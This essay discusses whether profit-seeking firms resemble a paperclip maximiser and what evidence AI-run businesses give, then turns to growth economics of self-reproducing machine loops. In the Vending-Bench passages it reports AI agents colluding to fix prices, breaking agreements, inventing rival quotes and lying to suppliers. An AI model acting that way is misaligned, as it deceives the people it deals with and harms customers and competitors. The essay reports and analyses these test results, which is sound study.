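*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had wondered why such a clever machine would never ask whether this was a good idea. He concluded that corporations don't ask either. The people who run them could, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

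Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the comparison and extended it, noting that the people who make up Facebook know that others enjoy meaningful friendships offline, though the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he rejected Chiang's inference that fear of AI is just Silicon Valley's fear of its own reflection. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. One of his commenters thought he had missed the point because Chiang was really writing about capitalism. But Chiang did write that the doomsayers' fears need not "reflect a real threat", so Alexander did have a claim to dispute. If corporations really are optimisers with the wrong goals, that is if anything a reason to worry more about AI.

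The comparison between firms and the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, is weakest where it treats a firm's goal as fixed. A firm's owners can change its goal at their next meeting, while the maximiser, as Stross himself notes, cannot change its own. Chiang ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, which would be pointless if they could pursue only one thing. An AI-run firm might resemble the maximiser more than any existing corporation does, since its owners could write a goal into the software and leave out the staff who might question it.

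### Whether the law requires profit

People who see firms as profit-maximising machines sometimes add that company law makes them so. They usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Supreme Court of Michigan decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company was extremely profitable. He wanted to put the money into a huge new plant, cut the price of his cars and employ more people. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that a business corporation "is organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and ordered the company to pay its stockholders a dividend of about $19 million.

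Dodge v. Ford counts against the view that the law requires accumulation. Henry Ford wanted to reinvest the company's money, but the court made him pay out some of it to shareholders, including the Dodges, who were free to spend it. The court also declined to stop the new plant, on the ground that judges are not business experts. American courts still give directors a lot of discretion. A board that pays its workers well or gives to charity can nearly always argue that the company will benefit in the long run.

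The US Supreme Court went further in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The family that owned a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to paying for some kinds of contraception in its employees' health insurance. The government argued, among other things, that a for-profit company could not exercise religion. Justice Samuel Alito answered for the majority that modern corporate law does not require such companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else".

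The owners in *Hobby Lobby*, a religious freedom case, all agreed, so it doesn't settle what directors owe to shareholders who disagree with them. A Delaware court had ruled on that question in 2010, in a suit that eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site Craigslist, brought against the two men who controlled it. They had openly said that they were not running the site to make money for its shareholders, and the court struck down one of the measures they had taken to keep it that way. The law can therefore protect shareholders who want profit from directors who don't, but it doesn't make shareholders want profit or reinvest it.

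### What the argument needs

Where firms compete, those with lower costs or higher reinvestment tend to gain capital at the expense of the rest. This is a weaker version of the argument's first step, but it is enough for most of what follows. If AI managers are cheaper than human ones and at least as good, AI-run firms will tend to spread. This can happen without anyone wanting it, just as Alchian's travellers could take the road with petrol without knowing where the petrol was. Whether the spread of AI-run firms also makes workers redundant depends on wages.

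The weaker claim does not imply that people become redundant as buyers. That would require most wealth to pass to owners who don't want to consume, or who don't want what people consume. Selection favours patient owners, so this could happen, but it would depend on who is allowed to own things and what they want. An economy of AI-run firms whose patient human shareholders eventually spent their dividends would still serve people, though only those who own shares.

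If capitalism has no goal, we should also expect it to respond differently when a government tries to intervene. An agent that wanted to accumulate capital would anticipate a new law and use everything it controlled to prevent it. A market has nobody to do this. Oil companies lobby against electric cars and battery makers lobby for them, though both are after profit. In the interview with Lê, Land traces the origins of capitalism to the city states of northern Italy, which also had no common goal, so an engineer turned away by one could sell his skills to another.

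## How well AI can run a firm today

AI-run firms will spread through competition only if AI managers cost less than human ones and do the job about as well. The manager of a small shop chooses what to sell, sets prices, hires and supervises staff, divides the budget, and settles disputes with employees, suppliers and customers. Managers of large companies do much of this through other managers, and also make decisions whose results may not be clear for years, such as whether to build a factory. Since 2025 a few companies have put AI in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, which provides some evidence of how well it does.

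### Why an AI manager might be cheaper

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in his essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that people pay too much attention to how clever AI will be and too little to the advantages of being software. A company with an excellent human manager may need ten years to train another, but it could copy an AI manager in minutes, along with everything the AI had learned. The AI could also work faster than a person, and copies in different departments could pool their knowledge, whereas a human chief executive hears about most of the company through summaries of summaries. Patel imagines Google using copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to replace all its middle managers, review every change to its code and conduct all its negotiations.

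The saving from copying depends on how many copies a firm can use. Suppose a chain pays 200 shop managers $60,000 a year each, or $12 million. If software to replace them costs $2 million a year to develop and $10,000 a year to run in each shop, the chain would spend $4 million instead. A business with a single shop would spend more than $2 million to save $60,000, so it would have to rent the software from a supplier that serves many firms. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave in business, has begun to offer something like this. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September the company announced Pion, a platform that gives AI agents email, a phone, a browser and banking so that they can run a customer's business. Pion currently has a waiting list.

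Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh are more cautious in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which surveys how agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision might change the economy. They treat the effect on firms as largely an open question, and also ask what institutions markets would need to keep working well.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The agent looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, weather and season. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and deliveries may arrive late or not at all. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent can see only a small part of this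 history at a time, so it has to rely on its own notes for the rest. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

In February 2026 Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with just over $8,000 on average, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. By late July Claude Opus 5 led with $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Opus 5 made about 18 percent of that, and Gemini 3 Pro less than 9 percent.

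Andon Labs calculated the $63,000, though, rather than observing anyone earn it. The company assumed that a good player would study the first 60 days of sales, stock the most profitable product that any model had found (large bags of Doritos), and talk suppliers into halving their prices. This is a reasonable way to measure how much more the models could have earned, but not how well an ordinary small-business owner would do. The simulation also leaves out much of management, since the agent has no staff to hire and no landlord or inspector to deal with.

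### Price-fixing in the competitive version

In Vending-Bench Arena, several AI agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. In July 2026 Andon Labs set Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent knew that its rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. TechFeed reports that Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that appears to be its score from playing alone.

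All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

This is an old problem for cartels. Suppose the three machines together sell 300 bottles a day. If they all charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each makes a profit of $65 a day. If one charges a cent less and takes all the customers, it makes $192 and the others make nothing. Every firm in a cartel, whether run by humans or AI, therefore has a reason to break the agreement.

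Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices, and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. At one point it recognised that fixing prices might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors again and suggested that the rivals divide up the products between them.

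The agents are instructed to maximise profit, and only their final balance counts toward the score. The test therefore suggests what could happen if an owner wrote a profit target into the software and added little else, but it doesn't show that the models would pursue profit without being told to. It is also unclear whether the models treated the scenario as real, a doubt that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson raised himself. A model that treats the scenario as a game may break agreements it would keep in a real shop.

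If dishonest managers earned more, competition would tend to favour them wherever the law failed to catch them. The evidence on whether they do earn more is mixed. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed no deception that the company could find, but also made less money. The next month, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the old tactics. It lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock, and in the company's other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But Sol won the July contest while breaking far fewer agreements than Opus 5 did.

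### Project Vend

Andon Labs also helps run real vending businesses. In 2025 it and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs staff refilled the fridge for an hourly fee.

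Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused to order dangerous goods. It was much worse at making money, and the shop ran at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount although nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic, agreed that this was a problem when someone pointed it out, and was offering discounts again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

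Anthropic nevertheless thought it plausible that AI middle managers would arrive before long, because an AI only has to match human performance at lower cost and many of the failures looked fixable. The second phase partly supported this view. Anthropic reports in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) that Claudius moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Prices and waiting times increased, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business also opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the procedures Claudius had to follow.

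Putting Claudius under a chief executive, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, helped less. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Staff found on some mornings that the two agents had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence".

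Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. This complicates Patel's argument for copying, because a human boss often catches a mistake by thinking differently from the employee who made it, while a copy is likely to repeat it. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, both agents were keen, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

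A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, did better. Anthropic says this was partly because it had a clearly separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. This suggests that an AI-run firm may gain more from dividing the work than from adding a layer of management.

Even in the second phase, the agents needed a lot of human help to deliver and stack the goods and to get out of awkward situations with customers. *Wall Street Journal* journalists got their office's machine to give away its entire stock. Yet by June 2026 Petersson was telling *Fortune* that he doubted humans could do much better than the AI at Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His own company's estimate for the simulated business implies that there is still plenty of room to improve, but he may be right about a fridge in a friendly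 office, where customers tell the AI what they want and the supplier isn't trying to cheat it.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, was a harder test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

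The founders were right. In September Slashdot quoted a reporter for the local news site SFGATE, who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the token cost, the price of the text the AI reads and writes. The real loss may be larger than $40,000. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, an employee said the backers would cover the rent and operations for three years so that the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit.

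Much of the trouble came from Luna's choice of goods. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles, none with a price tag. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds that Luna often reordered products that weren't selling. Luna was better at making arrangements with people. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about its first 13 days, it said it had agreed to sell local artists' work on commission and had started a book club. It also expected novelty to bring people in only once.

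Luna, an AI store manager, was lenient with its employees. It answered "no worries" when they were late, gave them days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend one of them money. Then in August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and that someone had to remind it.

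It is unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Petersson describes his company's businesses as having no human decision-makers, but the SFGATE reporter thought Luna still needed people to approve any decision it made. One of the clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He doesn't always go when Luna sends him to the back room, because that would leave the shop unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking the cover of an electrical fitting for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Even so, he called it a "decent manager".

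### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge with a budget of about $21,000. Human baristas make the coffee. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

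Mona did less well at day-to-day ordering. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that Mona forgets its orders once they drop out of the text it can see at one time (cited in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

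Today's agents don't automatically have the memory advantage that Patel describes. Copies could share a record of every order, but each copy also has to check it at the right time. A better stock system would probably have prevented the napkin mistake, just as showing Claudius its costs reduced sales at a loss. It would have helped less with the eggs, which Mona bought because it didn't account for how the kitchen would cook them.

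Willison objects that some of the burden falls on people who never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel mistaken orders. It also sent the police a sketch of the proposed outdoor seating without ever having seen the street, and the police returned the sketch for revision. A firm may look more efficient than it is if it saves on management by having outsiders correct its errors.

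By mid-May, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona had taken a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to PBS's *The barista is human*. Some of the spending was on one-off set-up costs, so there was hope that the finances would improve, but they were still poor in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs match or exceed the takings.

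Suppose ten customers a day spend $8 each. The $80 would not pay one barista for a full day, let alone cover the rent. If Mona's tokens also cost $80 a day, Mona would still be cheaper than a full-time human manager. But a café this quiet would not have one, because the owner would do the ordering after closing. The token bill would matter less to a busy café, as long as the bill grew more slowly than sales.

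We can't tell from either business how well a human would have done with the same premises and money. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, and a good manager can easily fail in a bad location. A fairer test would be to open several similar cafés at once and choose at random which ones AI manages.

In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona told a visitor that the café had to make money to survive. So far this has not been true. The café had less than $5,000 left in May and has had hardly any customers since, so it has presumably needed more money from Andon Labs to stay open. Friedman's exception for firms with outside resources fits both businesses. Their survival shows that somebody finds the experiment worth paying for, but it is little evidence of whether AI-run shops could survive in competition.

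### Steve-001 and its three businesses

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, decided to buy businesses that already had customers. Two of its founders previously started Maluuba, an AI laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017. Skyfall began with games, and in late 2025 it published a theme park simulator in which human players did several times better than the leading AI agents. In July 2026 the company announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small online business and try to double its revenue within six months.

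*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. As of 9 November, one business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, another's revenue was 3 percent below its level at purchase, and Skyfall had owned the third for too short a time to judge.

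The first of these is the best commercial result that any real AI-run business has reported, but revenue is not profit. If a shop's monthly revenue rises from $10,000 to $22,770 because its new owner spends $15,000 a month on advertising, the owner is worse off. Small businesses also often change quickly after a sale, whoever takes over. The figures come from Skyfall, which hopes to show that its product works. With only three businesses, one lucky result also makes a big difference.

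Steve-001 can also change how it is organised. During a website update, an agent responsible for growth gave the job to an engineering agent, which sent it back, and the two kept passing it between them. One of them lacked the access it needed to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when other agents disagree.

Skyfall's approach could spread AI management much faster than opening new shops, because a buyer with enough money can take over a business that already has customers and replace its management at once. Skyfall looked for software companies run by their owners or by a handful of staff and contractors, and planned to offer any workers a severance package. These companies need little physical work, whereas Andon Market still needs somebody to stand behind the counter. An online software business with no employees would come close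 to a fully automated firm.

### From a café to a large company

Petersson told *Fortune* that the danger to established companies would come from new companies with almost no humans. He said AI does better at running simpler operations, and estimated that it could already run a vending machine company, but was about two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care.

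Before a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the company asked roughly 25 *Fortune* journalists to send requests to Vendo, an AI agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo resisted their attempts to trick it, including one with a forged letter from the hotel, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Petersson said the agent handles a single task well but struggles with a hundred at once.

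A large company could get around this by giving each of many agents a narrow job, much as Anthropic did with its clothing agent. It would also have better records than a new café and more people to notice mistakes. But copying an AI manager copies its bad decisions too. If AI managers at each of Walmart's roughly 10,000 shops repeated Mona's order of 6,000 napkins, the company would have 60 million.

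None of these businesses has yet had to make a decision whose results take years to appear. Andon Market has been open for less than a year, and its owner can reverse most of its mistakes by returning stock such as candles. A car company that builds the wrong factory can't undo it so easily, and may not discover the mistake for five years. There is little evidence so far on how AI would handle such choices, and collecting it would take years even if the models improved quickly.

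Petersson suggests that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where the AI fails. This would be useful for testing decisions such as how much stock to order, since the company could check them against its later sales. It would be less useful for testing prices, because the company would not know how customers would have responded to a price it never charged.

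Petersson expects top executives to keep their jobs but to have far fewer people under them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* finds instead that the largest savings come from replacing the people at the top. Skyfall's arrangement is closer to Petersson's guess, because its agents do the daily management and a human owner keeps the decisions that would be most expensive to get wrong.

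## Whether production could continue without human buyers and savers

The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm both sell to people, and most people get their money from wages. One objection to the idea of an economy with no place for humans is therefore that if AI takes over most jobs, people will have less to spend, firms will sell less, and further automation will stop being profitable. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes the extreme case, in which firms automate their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand".

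Firms also rely on savings from wages, such as pension contributions, to pay for some of their new machines. An economy that did without people would therefore need other buyers for its goods and other savers to fund its investment.

### Coal and iron to make more coal and iron

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919) answered the objection about buyers. Later economists, including Keynes, Schumpeter and Kalecki, respected his work, according to Burlamaqui (2025) in *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*. Tugan-Baranovsky started from Marx's division of the economy into one department that makes means of production, such as coal, iron and machines, and another that makes consumer goods.

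Suppose a factory owner pays a worker £50 a year, which the worker spends on bread and boots. The owner then replaces the worker with a machine that costs £50 a year in repairs, coal and oil. Bakers and bootmakers sell £50 less, but mines and machine makers sell £50 more, so total demand is unchanged. If the machine costs only £30 a year, the owner has £20 left to spend on a carriage or a second machine. Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that the size of the market does not depend on how much people consume. He thought firms could sell everything they made if they made it in the right proportions, and that crises happened when they got the proportions wrong.

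Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes the passage in which Tugan-Baranovsky takes this idea to its extreme. In the passage, machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps them all running. The capitalists can live in luxury, or they can accumulate, in which case the economy can use its coal and iron to produce more coal and iron each year until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might look like "utter nonsense" but insisted that it was true. cousin_it's suggestion that an AI company can consume energy as a person consumes food is a recent version of the same idea.

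In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the Polish-German socialist Rosa Luxemburg replied that Tugan-Baranovsky had proved nothing about real economies. She said he had copied Marx's table of the two departments with different figures, and that the table could balance every year indefinitely on paper. She was right that this doesn't show what real firms will do. But the objection about customers is that such an economy is impossible, and one consistent example is enough to answer that. Her complaint that he never checked whether the table was correct is more serious, because his scheme works only if coal and iron can produce more coal and iron than they use up.

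Tugan-Baranovsky's one piece of evidence was that industrial countries were expanding their output of machines and materials faster than their output of consumer goods. Luxemburg accepted this but thought it only reflected rising productivity, and she expected the shift to be even faster under socialism. She also quotes the German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who explained that a peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms may now help to make one shirt, including suppliers of the rails and steam engines used to transport the cotton. Most of these firms never sell to consumers, but they all depend on somebody buying shirts.

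Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, argued that the new machines would need more coal and oil, and that producing it would bring back demand for workers and their food. This was a good argument in 1925, but it fails if robots do the mining. He also argued that machines are ultimately used to make consumer goods. When the machine industry expands, textile mills get more looms and produce more linen, and if nobody can afford the linen, the whole chain of suppliers collapses. That is true of looms, but robots could mine ore or assemble other robots without ever contributing to consumer goods.

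Bukharin thought that if production really became a closed circle, it would have no economic meaning, and the last worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long". Alexander called his economy of algorithm-run companies pointless for much the same reason. Both may be right that such an economy would be pointless, but it could still grow.

### A loop of robots and steel

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* reduces the closed production loop to two companies. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys the robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots, even if nobody else wanted either.

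Whether the loop grows depends on how much it takes to make a robot. Suppose that a robot can mine 10 tonnes of steel a year (in Alexander's story, steel comes straight out of the ground). Building a new robot takes 20 tonnes of steel and half a year of another robot's work, and 10 percent of the robots wear out each year. The two companies start with 100 robots and put 80 of them to work in the mine:

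- The 80 miners produce 800 tonnes of steel, which is enough for 40 new robots.
- The other 20 robots have time to build exactly 40.
- Ten old robots wear out, so the companies have 130 robots at the end of the year.

The stock grows by 30 percent a year and reaches nearly 1,400 robots after ten years, although no human has bought anything.

If a robot takes 100 tonnes of steel to build instead of 20, the best the companies can do is put about 95 robots in the mine and leave five to build. The miners produce enough steel for about 9.5 new robots a year, but ten wear out, so the stock shrinks by about half a percent a year. With these numbers, the loop can sustain itself only if a robot takes 95 tonnes or less. Human customers couldn't change that limit, because it depends only on what the robots can do.

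Steel and robots also have prices in this loop, even though nobody consumes either. In the version that grows, building a robot takes 20 tonnes of steel and half a year of another robot's work, which could have mined 5 tonnes, so a new robot costs 25 tonnes. A mining robot mines 10 tonnes a year and loses 2.5 tonnes of value to wear. Its owner therefore earns 7.5 tonnes a year on an investment of 25, a return of 30 percent.

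This helps answer another of Bukharin's objections. Tugan-Baranovsky also held that coal and iron get their value from the consumer goods they help to make, and Bukharin asked how they could be worth anything if they were never used to make boots or grain. In the loop, steel is worth something because it can be traded for robots, and robots are worth something because they help produce steel. But somebody still has to want one of them, and the loop doesn't explain why anyone would.

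The same robots could also make things for people. If the owners wanted to keep the stock at 100, they would need only ten new robots a year. Five robots could build these from 200 tonnes of steel while the other 95 mined 950 tonnes, leaving 750 tonnes a year for bridges and saucepans.

### The general case

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in a paper he published in German in 1937. His economy has any number of goods and any number of production processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others. To find how fast it can grow, choose a mix of processes and divide the output of each good by the amount the processes use up. The good with the lowest ratio holds back all the rest. The economy's growth factor is the highest value that this lowest ratio can reach:

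α = max over mixes of processes [ min over goods (output ÷ input) ]

The economy can expand without selling anything to anyone outside it if α is above 1, but it must shrink if α is below 1. Treated as a single process, a year in the robot loop turns 100 robots into 130, so α is 1.3. With the expensive robots, α is about 0.995. Von Neumann also proved that, under his assumptions, the rate of interest equals the rate of growth, as in the loop, where both are 30 percent.

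Von Neumann's model economy includes human workers, but he treated their food like any other input and assumed that everything beyond the necessities of life goes back into production. Replacing the workers with AI would change the list of inputs but not the mathematics.

Such a loop is hard to achieve because it has to produce every input it uses, apart from those that nature supplies without limit. If each robot needs an hour of a human engineer's time every year, the number of robots cannot outgrow the number of engineers for long. Needing even one kind of chip that only people can make would limit growth in the same way. Alexander said he did not know whether a whole economy's worth of products could form such a loop.

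Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economists' growth models imply if machines can make more machines without human help. In the simplest case, the stock of machines grows each year at the rate

sA − d

where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out. In the robot loop, A is 0.4, because 100 robots can build 40. With everything reinvested, growth is 0.4 − 0.1, or 30 percent. If the owners reinvest only a quarter of the output, growth is zero, which is the case that left 750 tonnes of steel for people.

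Machines could form a closed loop, in which they produce more machines, without being able to do every job. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines multiply without human labour while people still help to produce consumer goods. The loop could therefore grow quickly while people still worked as cooks and nurses.

Tugan-Baranovsky's circle stopped when the minerals ran out, and a shortage of natural resources could stop this one too. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is a long way off. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. If machines did all the work and the owners of land and minerals always received 5 percent of income, growth would settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would give growth of 20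 percent. But if machines cannot easily make up for a scarce resource, its owners receive a growing share of income and growth eventually stops.

### Why anyone would finance it

Alexander doubted that anyone would set up a loop on purpose. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to humans, later ones could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve human wants directly or indirectly. A rich person could pay to create a loop, but Alexander asked, "why would they want to?" He concluded that one would form only by accident, and gave the example of two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million.

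People might invest in a loop of robots that only make robots because they expect to profit from it. At the example's 30 percent annual return, $1 million grows to almost $14 million in ten years, and the investor can then buy the yacht. During those ten years, the loop looks exactly like one that serves nobody. Alexander's argument establishes that the first investors must want something and expect to be able to sell their robots for it later, but not that a loop could only be an accident.

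A loop could also lose its connection with human wants after it started. Alexander imagines a philanthropist whose automated charity for mathematical research ends up with 0.1 percent of the economy's wealth. He thought this would matter little, because such an entity has influence only in proportion to its money. But if the charity's software reinvested everything, the charity would gain on owners who spend, as Ash gained on Birch. If its wealth grew by 30 percent a year and everyone else's by 20 percent, it would own half of all wealth after about 86 years.

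Physical and financial self-sufficiency are separate. The robot loop is physically self-sufficient because it can make everything it uses, but it will still shrink if its owners take out more than three quarters of what it produces. A car company that pays for its new factories out of profit is financially self-sufficient, even if it depends on 100,000 workers.

Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman study the financial side in their October 2026 paper, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They treat AI as labour in production, because it takes over workers' tasks, and as capital in accumulation. An investor can buy more AI and receive what it earns, which nobody can do with a human worker. When AI takes over a job, the income from that work moves from someone who lives on wages to an owner who can use it to buy more AI.

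Automation becomes self-financing when

(saving rate × capital income) + (saving rate × AI income) ≥ required investment

The two saving rates can differ. The required investment covers replacing worn-out machines and AI capacity, maintaining the AI's abilities, and extending automation to new tasks at a given pace. Wages are not in the condition because the question is whether automation could continue if workers saved nothing.

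Edhan and Hellman find that the condition can hold even when automation reduces total output. Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60, the owners of machines 30 and the owners of AI 10. Both groups of owners save half their income, a total of 20, which just covers the required investment. AI then takes over more tasks but does them less well than the workers did, so output falls to 98. Workers now receive 44, machine owners 29.4 and AI owners 24.6. Owners now save 27, so automation can continue unless the required investment has risen by more than 7.

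The model takes the pace of automation as given, so it doesn't explain why firms would automate tasks that AI does badly. One reason may be that the AI owners gain 14.6, while the workers lose 16. The condition can fail again later. In the paper's simplest version, the cost of a further step of the same size doubles when the share of tasks left to humans halves, and the extra saving from each step has to keep up with that rising cost.

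Workers' savings can stop mattering while firms still need their labour, or the reverse. More AI capacity always adds to owners' saving, but its effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between people and AI when their relative costs change. If machine owners receive 30 percent of income, more AI lowers total wages when the elasticity is above about 3.3 and raises them when it is below. If wages rose, people would still have money to spend even though nobody needed their savings. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while that money is still useful, because they expect wages to shrink.

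### Why there could still be a slump

In Edhan and Hellman's model, whatever people save is available for investment, and firms never have trouble selling what they make. Keynes and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki independently saw why these assumptions can fail. As an essay in The New York Review of Books explains, firms' decisions to invest, not household saving, determine the pace of accumulation. When firms expect low profits, they order fewer machines, the people who make machines lose income, and demand falls further.

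Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, derived this theory from the same Marxian equations that Tugan-Baranovsky had used. The two results are compatible. *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* describes a Keynesian reading of Tugan-Baranovsky in which ever-rising investment can always make up for missing consumer demand, but this works only as long as firms keep ordering capital goods.

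Bukharin overlooked this when he conceded to Tugan-Baranovsky that, in a truly closed circle of coal and iron, too much iron could only mean too little coal, so both could not be in surplus at once. This is true if the two industries barter, but not if they use money. Suppose the owners of the 100 robots become nervous, order 20 new ones instead of 40, and keep the rest of their income as cash. Half the steel goes unsold and half the builders stand idle. The stock of robots grows by 10 percent instead of 30, even though the robots are as capable as before.

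Automation may itself cause such a shortfall. *The AI Layoff Trap* models an industry in which each firm ignores the sales its rivals lose when it lays off workers. Suppose there are ten firms, a worker costs $100 a day and an AI replacement costs $60. Workers spend 90 percent of their pay on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 20 percent of their lost pay from new work or benefits. Each layoff then costs the industry $72 a day in sales. The firm that makes it saves $40 and bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or $7.20, so it goes ahead. But if all ten firms replace one worker each, each saves $40 but loses $72 in sales.

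A monopolist would hold back from automating, because it would bear the whole $72 cost. A tax of $64.80 on each replaced job would make each of the ten firms bear the full cost too. A basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but it would not change any firm's incentive to automate.

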